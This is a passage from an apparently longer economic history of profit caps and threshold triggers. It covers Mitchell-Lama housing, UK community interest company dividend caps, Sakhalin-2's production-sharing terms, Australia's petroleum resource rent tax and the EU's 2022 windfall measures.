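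The welfare organisation AWO's *Neue Wohngemeinnützigkeit* (2024) estimates the rule's initial reach at about 100 organisations and 105,000 tenants. The tenants' federation Deutscher Mieterbund objected that the rule helped only a few organisations that were already charities. The governing coalition had also planned to subsidise investment, but the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion) acknowledged that the subsidies would have to come later. The Protestant welfare organisation Diakonie (2024) feared that hardly anyone would use the rule without them, because letting homes on these terms might not cover the costs.

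### Mitchell-Lama and the right to leave

New York State's Mitchell-Lama programme produced housing for middle-income residents from 1955 to 1978. According to the Furman Center's *Mitchell-Lama*, developers received low-interest mortgages and property tax relief in exchange for limits on their profits and on tenants' incomes. A city or state housing agency supervised each building. The news site City Limits reports that developers also received cheap land, and gives their return as 6% a year.

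Owners could leave the programme, and its profit cap, after a minimum period. Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) write that this period was originally 35 years. The state cut it to 15 years in 1959 to encourage construction, and a 1961 law set it at 20. An owner who wanted to leave also had to pay off the mortgage.

The right to leave could be worth more to an investor than the yearly return. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million, receives $60,000 a year and leaves after 20 years with a building worth $10 million net of debt. The overall return is about 15% a year, even though no annual payment exceeds 6%. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the $10 million is worth $2.1 million at the start, but it would be worth only $0.7 million if the investor had to wait 35 years. Shortening the wait was therefore a generous concession to developers, and it cost the state nothing until owners began to leave.

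More than 149,000 homes were built under Mitchell-Lama and a smaller, older programme for limited-dividend companies, according to a New York City report. By the mid-2000s, 113,810 remained, according to a city comptroller's report summarised by the property website CityRealty. So about 35,000 homes, or nearly a quarter, had left the programmes. More than 24,000 of them left before 2004, so roughly 11,000 must have left in the next few years.

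The comptroller's report attributed the departures to low interest rates, which made it cheaper to replace the subsidised mortgage, and to the soaring property market. The timing supports this. The last buildings, from 1978, had passed the 20-year mark by 1998, so newly eligible buildings can't explain why the pace increased after 2004. A comparison of expensive and cheap neighbourhoods would be stronger evidence. Owners of newer buildings also had more to gain from leaving, because the city's rent stabilisation rules limited rents after departure only in buildings that tenants had first moved into before 1974.

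Landlords left the Mitchell-Lama programme more readily than residents who owned their buildings together. Of the 113,810 remaining homes, 44,218 were rented and 69,592 were in cooperatives. City Limits reports that nearly 70,000 rented homes were built under the programme, so more than a third of these had left, compared with perhaps an eighth of the cooperative homes. Cooperative members also stood to gain from leaving, since they could then sell their flats at closer to the market price. They decided whether to leave, and people on the waiting list had no vote. City Limits quotes the view that a programme designed today probably wouldn't let members opt out.

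### Subsidy or cap?

| | Austria | Germany until 1990 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 3.5% of paid-in capital (2022) | 4% of paid-in capital | 6% |
| Received in exchange | No corporation tax, often cheap public loans and public land | No corporation tax | Cheap loans and land, relief from property tax |
| Way out for owners | Only at the paid-in sum | Parliament abolished the limit | After 20 years, once the mortgage was repaid |
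| Who checked the accounts | Auditing association and state government | Auditing association and supervisory board | City or state housing agency |

All three governments gave landlords public support, so that support, rather than the limits on profit, may explain the low rents. The Austrian federation itself attributes the associations' low rents to both their business model and housing subsidies. Kössl argues that the business model accounts for most of the difference. The Vienna building allows a rough check. The city lends the association €600 per square metre at 1% interest. If a bank would charge 2%, the city's loan saves €0.50 per square metre a month, about a fifth of the €2.3 by which limited-profit rents are lower. If a bank would charge 5%, it saves €2.00, nearly the whole difference. Kössl was writing after a long period of very low interest rates, when subsidised loans were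 worth unusually little.

Commercial developers can usually apply for the same public loans, so the loans don't fully explain why limited-profit associations charge lower rents. But Vienna limits the rent on any home built with its loans. Part of the low rent therefore comes from the loan conditions and would exist without the Limited-Profit Housing Act.

The effect of the cap is easier to see after the owner has repaid the loans. A New York landlord could then leave the programme and raise the rent, whereas an Austrian association has to lower its rent. Both had cheap loans, so the loans alone can't explain the difference. Austrian associations remain exempt from corporation tax, but the exemption is worth less to them because they can make only a small profit.

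The two systems also raised money from different people. New York offered an early exit to attract commercial developers. Austria's associations grew out of tenants' cooperatives, employers who needed housing for their workers, and municipalities, all of which had reasons to build other than a dividend. The associations also need little new share capital. In the Vienna example, loans pay for 82% of the building and the association's own money pays for 15%, which an established association can take from the surplus on its older buildings. A young company that depends on investors looking for a high return has no such surplus, so it could not easily adopt a 3.5% cap.

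## Community interest companies in the United Kingdom

The UK Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in 2004 for businesses that want to use their profits for public benefit. Founders of a CIC accept a limit on profits without getting the tax advantages of a charity, whereas Austria, Germany and New York gave landlords tax relief or cheap loans in return for a limit. Some CICs are repair workshops run by volunteers, and a few have a turnover of more than £100 million. Officials expected about 200 new CICs a year (*Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2017/18*, 2018). In the year to March 2025 there were 8,376 new ones, which brought the total to 37,081 (*Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025*, 2025). Most CICs, however, have no shareholders.

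### The asset lock and the three kinds of company

Every CIC has an asset lock, a set of rules that reserves its assets and most of its profits for the community. A CIC may not transfer assets for less than they are worth. If it closes, any assets left after it pays its debts go to another organisation with an asset lock, such as a charity. Shareholders therefore can't let profits build up inside the company and then collect them by winding it up. The lock also limits dividends and some kinds of interest.

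Founders choose between three kinds of CIC. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. The members receive no dividends and promise a small sum towards the company's debts if it fails. The other two kinds have shareholders and differ in who may receive dividends. The figures below come from the CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013), which reports on a public consultation and the decisions that followed.

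| Kind of company | Who may receive dividends | Proportion of the 8,666 CICs in November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by guarantee | Nobody | 78% |
| Limited by shares, "schedule 2" | Only organisations with an asset lock, with no limit | 10% |
| Limited by shares, "schedule 3" | Private investors, within limits | 13% (1,107 companies) |

The dividend cap therefore applied to about one CIC in eight.

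### How the limits worked

A CIC with private shareholders may pay out no more than 35% of its distributable profit as dividends. It must keep the rest or spend it on the community. Until 2014, a second limit capped the dividend per share at a percentage of the share's paid-up value (the money the company received for it).

| | From 2005 | From 2010 | From October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dividends together | 35% of distributable profit | 35% | 35% |
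| Dividend on each share | Bank of England rate plus 5 points | 20% of paid-up value | No limit |
| Interest linked to performance | Bank of England rate plus 4 points | 10% of the debt | 20% of the debt |

A company that paid less than the maximum dividend per share could carry the unused amount forward for up to four years, much as Victorian gas companies could make up for earlier low dividends. *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* abolished both the limit per share and the carry-forward. Shareholders have no vote on the caps. The regulator can raise or lower a cap with the responsible minister's approval, but only legislation can remove one.

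The two dividend limits affected different companies. After 2010, the limit per share was the stricter of the two only if a company's profit exceeded 57% of its paid-up capital (20 divided by 35). If investors had put in £100,000 and the company made £20,000, the 20% limit per share would have allowed £20,000 of dividends, but the limit of 35% of profit allowed only £7,000, a return of 7%. The limit per share therefore usually had no effect on investors who had put in substantial sums, and it mattered most to founders who had paid almost nothing for their shares.

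The original limit had been much tighter. When the Bank of England's rate was 0.5%, that limit allowed a dividend of 5.5%, which was the stricter limit for any company whose profit exceeded about 16% of its capital.

The interest limit applies only to loans whose payments depend on the company's performance, because an investor could otherwise take most of the profit as interest. A CIC can pay the normal commercial rate on an ordinary loan. In the regulator's example, a company borrows £150,000 and agrees to pay the lender 25% of its turnover. When it still owes £140,000 and has a turnover of £50,000, it pays £12,500, which is within the 10% limit of £14,000. If turnover then rose to £200,000, the agreed payment would be £50,000, but the lender could receive only £14,000 under the 10% limit or £28,000 under the 20% limit.

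The interest limit was originally based on what banks charged social enterprises for ordinary loans and overdrafts. A lender whose payments depend on the borrower's success takes more risk than a bank, so it isn't surprising that few CICs found such lenders.

### The argument for abolishing the limit per share

Sara Burgess, who became the regulator in 2007, consulted on the caps in 2009 and raised two of them in 2010. She consulted again in 2013 and decided that the limit per share should be removed. Her example was a company whose four founding directors hold one £1 share each. It makes £2,858 of distributable profit, and the 35% limit on total dividends allows it to pay out £1,000. Without the limit per share, each director would receive £250. Even with a limit per share of 40%, double the actual figure, each would receive 40p and would need 625 shares to receive the full £250.

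The four directors have invested £4 between them, so £1,000 a year is a very large return on their money. Burgess regarded it as a reward for the work they had put in, or "sweat equity". The underlying dispute was about what the cap should be measured against. Founders who contribute labour receive almost nothing if the cap is based on money invested, while a cap based on profit treats them and investors alike.

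She also argued that the limit per share made shares hard to sell, because a buyer's dividends would still depend on what the first owner had paid. This is only partly right, since a £1 share that reliably paid 20p a year would be worth £4 to an investor content with 5%. The limit did stop the share price from rising any further as the company became more profitable. Many founders and investors also wrongly believed that the law banned sales above the paid-up value.

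Three facts supported her case:

- Fewer than a quarter of CICs were limited by shares, compared with more than 95% of ordinary companies.
- The increase of 2010 had not changed that proportion.
- Very few CICs had ever declared a dividend, and nearly all of those had calculated it wrongly.

Of the 38 respondents who answered her questions, 22 called the double cap too cumbersome, nine disagreed and seven had no view. One fund manager wrote that its funds had never invested in a CIC and were "very unlikely to do so if the current restrictions remain". Only six of the 38 were CICs. The rest were mostly funders, professional firms and representative bodies, which were better placed to know what investors wanted than what founders wanted.

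The nine who disagreed included many organisations in or close to the co-operative movement. They worried that CICs would attract speculative investors and come to resemble ordinary businesses. One argued that if companies paid out more of their profit while they were running, there would be little point in locking up what remained when they closed. Another expected donations to social enterprises to fall. Some also questioned whether the caps had deterred anyone, since the CIC form was new and there was little evidence either way. An opponent of a related proposal, to stop measuring dividends against paid-up value, predicted that ownership would pass to profit-seekers "who will look for other ways to undermine the asset lock".

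Burgess replied that the 35% limit would still protect the community's share. She rejected proposals to raise it to 49%, which would have reduced that share from 65% to 51%. She doubled the interest cap, after eight respondents favoured raising it, nine removing it and ten keeping it. Both changes took effect on 1 October 2014, according to the CIC Regulator's *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014).

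One of her arguments was weak. She expected close to 1,000 CICs to close in 2013, many for lack of investment, and thought the limit per share was partly responsible, but the limit did not apply to seven in eight CICs. Her successor reported that most CICs that close do so within two years and without ever trading. *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2018/19* (2019) adds that success in attracting funds depended less on legal form than on meeting funders' requirements, such as having a business plan and filed accounts.

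### What followed

The proportion of community interest companies limited by shares rose slightly, from 22% in November 2013 to 23.5% in March 2017, according to the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2016/17* (2017). It then fell to 16% by March 2022, the latest date for which there is a breakdown, according to the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2021/22*. If the limit per share had been deterring founders from choosing this form, it should have become more common after 2014.

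| March | Limited by guarantee | Limited by shares | Proportion limited by shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,182 | 2,740 | 23.0% |
| 2017 | 9,987 | 3,068 | 23.5% |
| 2018 | 10,964 | 3,290 | 23.1% |
| 2019 | 12,358 | 3,371 | 21.4% |
| 2020 | 15,466 | 3,438 | 18.2% |
| 2022 | 21,825 | 4,240 | 16.3% |

The number of community interest companies grew by 14,143 between 2016 and 2022, and companies limited by shares made up 1,500 of that increase, or 11%. These figures are net of closures, so the proportion among new registrations may have been somewhat different. They also combine the two kinds of share company, so they can't be used to tell how many companies must now observe the dividend cap.

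Other changes could have hidden a small effect of the reform. Online registration began in March 2019, and the pandemic then produced a surge of new CICs, many of which were probably small groups with no use for shareholders. But the number of CICs limited by shares had nearly stopped growing before the pandemic. According to the CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2020/21* (2021), it rose by only 67 in the year to March 2020, while the number limited by guarantee rose by 3,108.

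The regulator's annual reports give no total for dividends, so it is unclear whether CICs have paid more in dividends since 2014. Each company must state its dividends in a yearly report on the public register, and a researcher could add them up. Burgess promised to review the changes three years after the legislation passed, which would have been in the autumn of 2017. The annual report for that year doesn't mention a review, though one may still have taken place.

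### Why an investor might prefer to lend

Unlike the other limits in this history, the remaining 35% limit is a fraction of profit. A Victorian gas company's shareholders gained nothing from extra profit once their dividend had reached 10%. A CIC's shareholders can receive up to 35p of every additional pound of profit, so they always have some interest in higher profits. But the limit also applies from the first pound, so it reduces modest returns as well as large ones and may discourage people from investing at all.

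Suppose a CIC needs £100,000 for a project that will earn £15,000 a year, ignoring tax.

| | Sells shares | Borrows at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Interest | £0 | £8,000 |
| Distributable profit | £15,000 | £7,000 |
| Maximum dividend to the new investor | £5,250 | £0 |
| Investor's return | 5.25% | 8% |
| Left in the company | £9,750 | £7,000 |

The lender receives more than the shareholder and gets paid first if the company fails. The project would have to earn almost 29% to give a shareholder 10% in dividends. The company would rather sell shares, but it would struggle to find a buyer.

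Investors' behaviour after 2014 fits this calculation. That year the government introduced Social Investment Tax Relief, which gave individuals 30% tax relief on risk capital they put into charities, CICs and community benefit societies. The scheme raised more than £3.4 million in its first two years. Simon Rowell of Big Society Capital, which funds social investment, wrote in the 2016/17 annual report that CICs appeared to account for about a quarter of this. That is only about £850,000, a small sample, but CICs raised all of it through loans and none through shares, even though the limit per share had gone and investors had a new tax incentive.

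### Did the cap deter investors, or did founders not want them?

The caps may have kept investors out. Funders told Burgess that they avoided CICs, and advisers said that entrepreneurs who needed capital registered ordinary companies instead. If so, the companies that the cap affected most are not on the CIC register, and a count of CICs can't show how many founders considered the form and rejected it. The 2014 reform isn't a clean test of this either, because it removed the limit that mattered to founders but kept the one that mattered to investors.

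Alternatively, most founders may never have wanted shareholders. In a survey by the CIC Association, the companies' membership body, grants were the most popular source of funding. About half of the respondents saw equity investment as an opportunity and 16% saw it as a threat, according to Civil Society's *CIC Association recommends changes to dividend cap* (2013). The organisers wrote to more than 7,000 companies and 135 responded. Companies interested in shares were probably the most likely to respond.

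Many CICs also had no profit to share. A 2017 survey by the membership body Social Enterprise UK, which the regulator quoted in the 2017/18 report, found that 43% of CICs had made a profit in the past year and 29% had broken even. Most therefore could not have paid a dividend out of that year's profit, whatever the limit.

UnLtd, a charity that supports social entrepreneurs, had helped 30 CICs through its programme for ventures that wanted investment and rapid growth. Of these, 13 (43%) were limited by shares, nearly twice the proportion among all CICs at the time. Founders who want investors choose shares more often, which suggests that the overall proportion is low partly because few founders want investors. But the other 17 companies in the programme still chose the form that can't issue shares. UnLtd found that CICs had an advantage over other companies in winning public grants and contracts.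 The founder of one CIC, Wellbeing Enterprises, said that the asset lock reassured funding bodies that his company existed for social benefit.

The second explanation probably accounts for most of the register. Parliament designed a form that appeals to people seeking grants and public contracts, who rarely need shareholders. The 35% limit may deter the minority who do, but nobody has tested what would happen without it. Abolishing the per-share limit seems to have had little lasting effect on the choice of form. The 2010 increase had already stopped that limit from constraining most investors with substantial sums at stake, and it hadn't raised take-up either.

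A cap that deters investors may be doing what its supporters want. Lucy Findlay of Social Enterprise Mark, which accredits social enterprises, argued in the 2017/18 report that the dividend cap helps to keep CICs focused on their social goal. If the people most interested in profit never buy shares, they can't press the directors for higher prices or lower wages. The cap could therefore affect how companies behave by changing who owns them, even though hardly any of them pay a dividend. By contrast, a cap that an investor negotiates with a founder affects only someone who has already agreed to invest. But deterring investors may also force a company with a good use for risk capital to borrow, stay small or choose another legal form.

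### Directors' pay

The caps cover dividends and performance-related interest but not salaries. A company deducts its directors' pay before it calculates distributable profit, so the 35% limit never applies to that pay. In Burgess's example, four directors could take £1,000 in dividends from a profit of £2,858. If they instead raised their combined pay by £2,858, they would receive the full amount, about £714 each before tax.

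Much of this pay is proper. Founders who work for their company need wages, and a salary rewards their work more directly than a dividend does. This may be another reason why so few founders chose shares. But directors can also pay themselves more than their work is worth, and the company would then report little profit to limit. Austria partly prevents this in its housing associations by restricting managers' salaries.

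A CIC must disclose its directors' pay in the yearly report it files on the public register. Six of the 38 complaints listed in the CIC Regulator's *CIC Annual Report 22-23* were about directors' pay, as were two of the 36 made in 2024–25. These complaints are too few to show whether excessive pay is common.

### How the regulator enforces the rules

Parliament intended the regulator to have a light touch, and the office has rarely used its stronger powers. It first used its power to investigate a company in 2018–19, about 14 years after it opened. It reported no investigations in 2020–21 or 2021–22. In the 2022–23 report, the regulator was "delighted" not to have needed her powers against any of 28,878 companies. The CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2023 to 2024* (2024) records no formal investigations in 2023–24, and there were none in 2024–25.

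The office spent £380,212 in 2024–25, or about £10 for each company on the register. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, puts the Charity Commission's annual government budget at £37.9 million for more than 170,000 charities, or over £220 each. Charities may need closer supervision because they receive tax relief and public donations, but the difference is still large. The regulator, Andy King, is also chief executive of Companies House, which registers more than five million businesses. Nine part-time colleagues work with him on CICs.

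The office relies heavily on complaints but received only 36 in 2024–25. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 about CICs in the year to August 2025. Preston suspects most of the public has never heard of the CIC regulator. David Dawes, a former board member of Social Enterprise UK, once said the CIC regulator had "misinterpreted light-touch as not getting involved at all".

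The recent cases that Preston describes concern unlicensed street collections, fundraising and governance, not excessive dividends. They are evidence of weak supervision but not of shareholders evading the cap. Since so few companies had paid dividends by 2013, there may be little such evasion. Excessive pay and sales of assets below their value are more likely ways to take money out of a company, and detecting them requires judging what a director's work or a building is worth. Five of the 34 complaints in 2023–24 were about transfers of assets. The government now plans to merge the regulator into Companies House to "remove duplication and streamline processes", but had given few details by May 2026.

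## Oil, gas and power rules that take more once profits pass a threshold

Governments that own oil and gas often agree to a threshold trigger, which lets investors recover their costs and earn an agreed return before the public's share rises. Shareholders in a British community interest company, by contrast, share profit with the community from the first pound. The proposed Windfall Clause for AI companies is also a threshold trigger. Unlike a simple cap, a trigger usually leaves investors with part of every further dollar of profit, so they still gain from producing more or selling at a better price.

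Governments use triggers because nobody knows what oil will sell for in ten years. A royalty of 20% of sales is due even if a field barely covers its costs, so a company may leave a marginal field undeveloped. Suppose instead that investors require 10% a year and the government taxes only returns above 10%. The company owes no tax on a field that earns exactly 10%, so it develops the field. If prices soar, the government collects a large sum without renegotiating the contract. But it may wait a long time for its money or never get it.

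The two sides apply the threshold by keeping a running account of the money investors have not yet recovered. The balance grows every year at a fixed rate and falls by the cash the project earns. When it reaches zero, investors have earned exactly that rate. If the rate is higher than the return investors need, they lose little by delaying, much as an American utility gains from extra capital when its allowed return is too high.

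### The Sakhalin-2 agreement

Sakhalin-2 is an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast. Most of its gas is cooled to a liquid and shipped as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Russia signed a production-sharing agreement for the project in June 1994 with a consortium called Sakhalin Energy. Under such an agreement, a company pays to develop a field in return for part of the output. By the end of 2000, Shell owned 55% of the consortium, and the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned the rest.

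In a standard production-sharing agreement (PSA), the company recovers its costs and then splits the remaining output with the state. *The Sakhalin II PSA* (Rutledge, 2004), a report for environmental groups, shows that the Sakhalin II agreement also let the company earn a 17.5% real (after-inflation) return before any split.

| Company's real return so far | State's share of output, after royalty |
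|---|---|
| Below 17.5% | 0% |
| 17.5% reached (that year and the next) | 10% |
| After those two years, until 24% | 50% |
| 24% reached | 70% |

The state also received a 6% royalty on sales from the start and a 32% tax on the company's profits, but both rates were low. Royalties on comparable fields were generally 10% to 20%.

The contract's formula for the running account is

B(t) = B(t−1) × (1.175 + r) + N(t),

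where B is the balance, r is the inflation rate for American industrial goods and N is the project's net cash flow for the year. B is negative while the company is still spending, and sharing starts when it turns positive. Suppose the company spends the whole investment at the outset, the project then earns the same cash every year, and there is no inflation.

| Net cash each year | Sharing starts if the project cost $10 billion | If it cost $20 billion |
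|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Year 6 | Never |
| $4 billion | Year 4 | Year 13 |
| $5 billion | Year 3 | Year 8 |

At $3 billion a year, the more expensive project never reaches the threshold because the balance grows by $3.5 billion in the first year alone.

### The cost doubles

In May 2003, Sakhalin Energy estimated that the whole Sakhalin II project would cost about $10 billion. In July 2005, it warned that the second phase alone, which included the LNG plant, might cost $20 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Sakhalin II project's Phase 2 cost estimate rising* (2005).

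Even before that announcement, Rutledge had calculated that Russia would receive no share of the output until after 2021, assuming a total cost of $12 billion and an oil price of $24 a barrel. The company had expected to pay Russia $2.7 billion from the smaller first phase, but costs exceeded the plan by more than $800 million. Using the same oil price, Rutledge estimated that the overrun cut Russia's total to $2.1 billion. In his model, the state lost its entire $1.1 billion share of output but recovered about $600 million through the profit tax, because the company paid tax on the extra output it kept.

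Whether the company inflated its costs on purpose is a separate matter. Skidelsky (2007), in *Coming Out Negative in the Balance*, argued that it could have put off sharing indefinitely by spending enough to keep its return just under 17.5%. The arithmetic doesn't favour pure waste. Suppose the company would otherwise have to give the state half of each extra dollar. A dollar it wastes today grows in the account by 17.5% a year, and after n years the company keeps an extra half of that sum. If its own cost of capital is 12%, the gain is worth

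0.5 × (1.175 ÷ 1.12)^n

in today's money. That is 64 cents after five years, and it doesn't exceed the wasted dollar until year 15. Wasting money would therefore have been a poor strategy for a company that expected to reach the threshold soon.

A more plausible way to delay sharing profits is to invest in a project that earns something, but less than investors would normally accept. Rutledge's example is another LNG production line. He also cites Pedro van Meurs, a specialist in oil taxation, who reportedly concluded that under certain conditions the contract made it attractive to invest solely to reduce payments to the government. The problem also affected all spending, though less severely. Once the company expected to reach the threshold, the state bore part of every overrun, so the company had less reason to prevent one.

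Costs also rose for ordinary reasons. Lustgarten (2007), in *Shell shakedown*, lists labour costs rising by 20% a year, higher steel prices and an expensive change of route to protect whales. Contractors also told him that the company spent up to $15,000 a month on housing for some employees' families. Sakhalin Energy denied extravagance, and its chief executive pointed out that shareholders had supplied all of the $13 billion invested so far.

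The Sakhalin-2 contract had no annual limit on cost recovery and no list of excluded expenses. Many agreements let the company take no more than, say, 70% of each year's output to cover its costs, so that the state gets something from the start. Wälde (2005), in *The Sakhalin II PSA*, a comment on Rutledge's report, estimates that 15–20% of the world's production-sharing agreements have no such limit. Russia did have some control over costs. According to the Sakhalin Energy website, the state approves budgets and may audit expenses.

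### Gazprom takes control

Russia used that control and others. *Sachalin-II in der Schusslinie* (Bradshaw, 2006) reports that by autumn 2006 the government had still not approved the extra costs, and that regulators had carried out more than 200 inspections that year. Prosecutors declared the project's environmental approval illegal. Bradshaw thought the environmental problems were real but didn't believe they explained the government's sudden interest. A former deputy energy minister had hinted that the trouble would end if Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, joined the project.

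In December 2006 the three shareholders agreed to sell Gazprom 50% plus one share for $7.45 billion. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie had valued the whole project at $17.5 billion (The Moscow Times' *Gazprom Takes Control of Sakhalin-2*), so Gazprom paid about 15% less than the $8.75 billion that half would be worth. The original shareholders also agreed to bear $3.6 billion of the cost increase (energia.gr's *Sakhalin-2 Foreign Holders Foot $3.6B Shortfall* (2006)). A state oil company had calculated that figure when assessing how much of the increase was justified.

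In April 2007 the government also bought a special non-voting share in Sakhalin Energy for a nominal sum, reportedly $1. The Moscow Times' *State Won Big in Sakhalin Buy* reports that the share entitled the government to a dividend of $1.35 billion for 2007, more than the company's $939 million of earnings. An official involved in the deal said the dividends were meant to replace profits the state had lost through the overruns.

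It is hard to know how much the contract contributed to the takeover. Jonathan Stern of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Bransten (2006), in *Russia*, that Russia's position after the cost overrun was "untenable". He also said that the government was determined to control large energy projects, and that nobody would ever know whether it would have taken this one anyway. Gazprom was already negotiating for a quarter of the project before the new cost estimate became public.

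The trigger eventually worked. The Moscow Times' *Sakhalin-2 Recoups* (2012) reported that the company had recovered $24.5 billion of costs and begun to share production, about nine years before Rutledge's earliest date. Oil was then selling for more than $100 a barrel, over four times the price in his least favourable scenario, which made up for the doubling of the project's cost. But the government had already changed the owners five years before that. By the end of 2018, Russian budgets had received more than $25 billion from the project.

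Russia changed the ownership of the Sakhalin-2 project again during the war in Ukraine. A presidential decree of June 2022 moved the project to a new Russian company, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. Gazprom later bought Shell's former 27.5% stake for 94 billion roubles and booked a profit of 191 billion roubles on the deal, while Shell wrote off $1.6 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The war, rather than the production-sharing terms, was the main reason for this second transfer.

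### Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax

Since the late 1980s, Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax (PRRT) has taken 40% of an offshore oil and gas project's profit once the project has recovered its costs and an annual increase on them. Companies deduct the PRRT before they calculate ordinary company tax at 30%. Of an extra $100 of taxable profit, the PRRT takes $40, company tax takes $18, and the company keeps $42.

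A company that spends more than it earns carries the difference forward as a deduction for later years, and the law increases that amount annually to compensate for the wait. The original rates of increase were the government bond rate plus 15 percentage points for most exploration spending and plus 5 points for development. The table shows how $10 billion of unused deductions grows.

| Yearly increase | After 5 years | After 10 years |
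|---|---|---|
| 7% | $14.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 10% | $16.1 billion | $25.9 billion |
| 15% | $20.1 billion | $40.5 billion |

Deductions that grow by 15% a year double in five years even if the company spends nothing more. Large LNG plants take many years to build and start earning, so companies had accumulated more than A$200 billion of deductions by 2016. In 2019 the Australian government reduced the annual growth rate for deductions from new exploration spending to the bond rate plus 5 percentage points. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said in 2023 that no LNG project had yet paid any petroleum resource rent tax (PRRT) and that many would not pay significant amounts until the 2030s.

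Generous increases are only part of the explanation, because some projects were also expensive. Chevron's Gorgon, for instance, cost about US$54 billion against a first budget of US$37 billion. A tax on profits above a normal return is supposed to collect little from a project that hasn't earned that return.

The PRRT also applies to gas before liquefaction. When one company owns both the field and the plant, it sells the gas to itself, so a formula sets the price. Suppose the gas costs $4 a unit to produce, including a normal return, and would be worth $10 based on what LNG buyers pay, minus the cost of liquefaction and shipping. The formula roughly splits the difference and sets a price of $7, so only half of the $6 surplus falls under the PRRT. The tax rules themselves assign part of the profit to the side the PRRT doesn't tax, whereas American insurers moved profit to their pharmacies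 by choosing an internal price.

From 1 July 2023, Australia limited deductions under its petroleum resource rent tax to 90% of a project's assessable income (The New Daily's *Producers welcome Treasurer's budget tweak to petroleum resource rent tax* (2023)). The rule is similar to an annual limit on cost recovery, which Sakhalin-2 lacked. A project with A$5 billion of income and A$30 billion of deductions would previously have paid nothing. Now it could deduct only A$4.5 billion and would pay 40% of the remaining A$0.5 billion, or A$200 million.

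The limit works like a 4% royalty and mostly changes when companies pay, because they can carry unused deductions forward and use them later. It affects five large LNG projects, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Big corporations tax (Oil and gas)*, and applies only from seven years after a project starts producing. The office has examined a proposal to lower the limit to 80%, which would double the minimum payment to 8% of income.

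Revenue has stayed low. The government expected the 2023 limit to raise A$2.4 billion by mid-2027. In the May 2026 budget, it forecast total PRRT receipts of A$1.4 billion for 2025–26 and A$1.9 billion for 2026–27, then a decline to A$1.25 billion by 2029–30 (Kyabram Free Press' *Small beer*). That same year, it expects to collect A$3.1 billion from the tax on beer. The PRRT totals include revenue from older oil and gas fields, so they don't show how much the 2023 limit alone raised.

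Both sides cite the same budget. The Australia Institute's *Five ongoing facts about gas and tax in Australia* (2026) argues that Australia gives its gas away and needs a tax on gas exports. The industry association, Australian Energy Producers, points out in *Oil and gas industry delivers strong economic return for Australians, Budget confirms* that forecast receipts for the five years to 2029–30 rose by A$1.6 billion. The new forecasts total A$7.85 billion (Instats), so this is an increase of about a quarter, from a low base. The comparison with beer doesn't show how much profit above a normal return the gas companies made. An export tax would collect money sooner and more reliably than the PRRT, but it would also fall on projects that had not recovered their costs, which the PRRT was designed to avoid.

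### The European Union's measures of 2022

European governments introduced their thresholds after investors had built the power stations. Electricity prices reached record levels in 2022 as Russia cut gas supplies. Wholesale markets generally pay every generator the price charged by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which was then usually a gas plant. Owners of wind farms and nuclear stations received that price although their own costs had hardly changed.

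In October 2022 the EU adopted an emergency regulation with two limits on these gains. One capped the revenue of generators that did not burn gas or hard coal, such as wind, solar, nuclear and lignite plants, at €180 per megawatt-hour from December 2022 to June 2023. A nuclear station that sold power at €250 would lose up to €70 on each megawatt-hour, though governments could let generators keep a tenth of the excess.

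The other measure was a levy on oil, gas, coal and refining companies. It took at least 33% of their profits in 2022, 2023 or both above 120% of their average profits for 2018–2021. A company that had averaged €100 million and made €300 million in 2022 had a threshold of €120 million, so it owed at least 33% of the remaining €180 million, or about €59 million. The calculation ignored how much the company had invested. The average included 2020, when the pandemic depressed oil companies' profits, which lowered the threshold.

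The European Commission expected the measures to raise more than €140 billion, including €117 billion from the revenue cap. But wholesale prices then fell. In Germany they averaged about €250 in December 2022 and less than €130 in every month from January to June 2023, so a cap of €180 did not bind for most of its seven months. Even in December, many generators were delivering power they had sold months earlier for less. The cap can't have raised close to the original estimate, and the Commission did not propose to extend it.

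National governments could set stricter rules, and their choices varied widely.

| Country | Rule |
|---|---|
| France | Lower revenue caps for some technologies, including about €100 per megawatt-hour for wind and solar |
| Ireland | Levy of 75% on fossil-fuel profits above the threshold |
| Italy | Levy of 50% on profits more than 10% above the earlier average |
| Czech Republic | Extra tax of 60% on excess profits, which also covered large banks |
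| Spain | Charge of 1.2% on large energy companies' turnover |

Spain's charge had no profit threshold, which made its revenue easier to predict. The government expected about €2 billion a year from energy companies and collected about €1.6 billion in 2023.

The evidence on investment is mixed. Final decisions to build new wind farms in the EU fell sharply in 2022, and the wind industry's association partly blamed uncoordinated national caps. But turbine costs and interest rates were also rising fast. In 2023, offshore wind investment recovered strongly and the EU installed a record amount of solar power. Developers had planned many of those solar projects before the crisis, and those with fixed-price contracts had little to lose from a cap on market revenue.

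### Late changes and the cost of capital

Of the ways these rules failed, thresholds that prices no longer reached caused the least conflict. When European power prices fell below €180, governments collected little, but generators were no longer making the profits that had angered people. Growing deductions are more likely to cause a political dispute, because voters can see the gas being exported but not the accumulated deductions that delay the government's share for years. That delay gave Russia's government an argument for renegotiation, and in Australia it led to the 2023 limit on deductions and the current campaign for an export tax.

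Companies reply that late changes raise the cost of capital for everyone, and their logic is sound. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a project for five years and require 10% a year, so they need $16.1 billion back. If they see a one-in-four chance that the government will later take $4 billion, their expected loss is $1 billion, so they will invest only if the project promises $17.1 billion, or 11.3% a year. Some projects that would have gone ahead at 10% will not, and governments will have to offer better terms to attract the rest.

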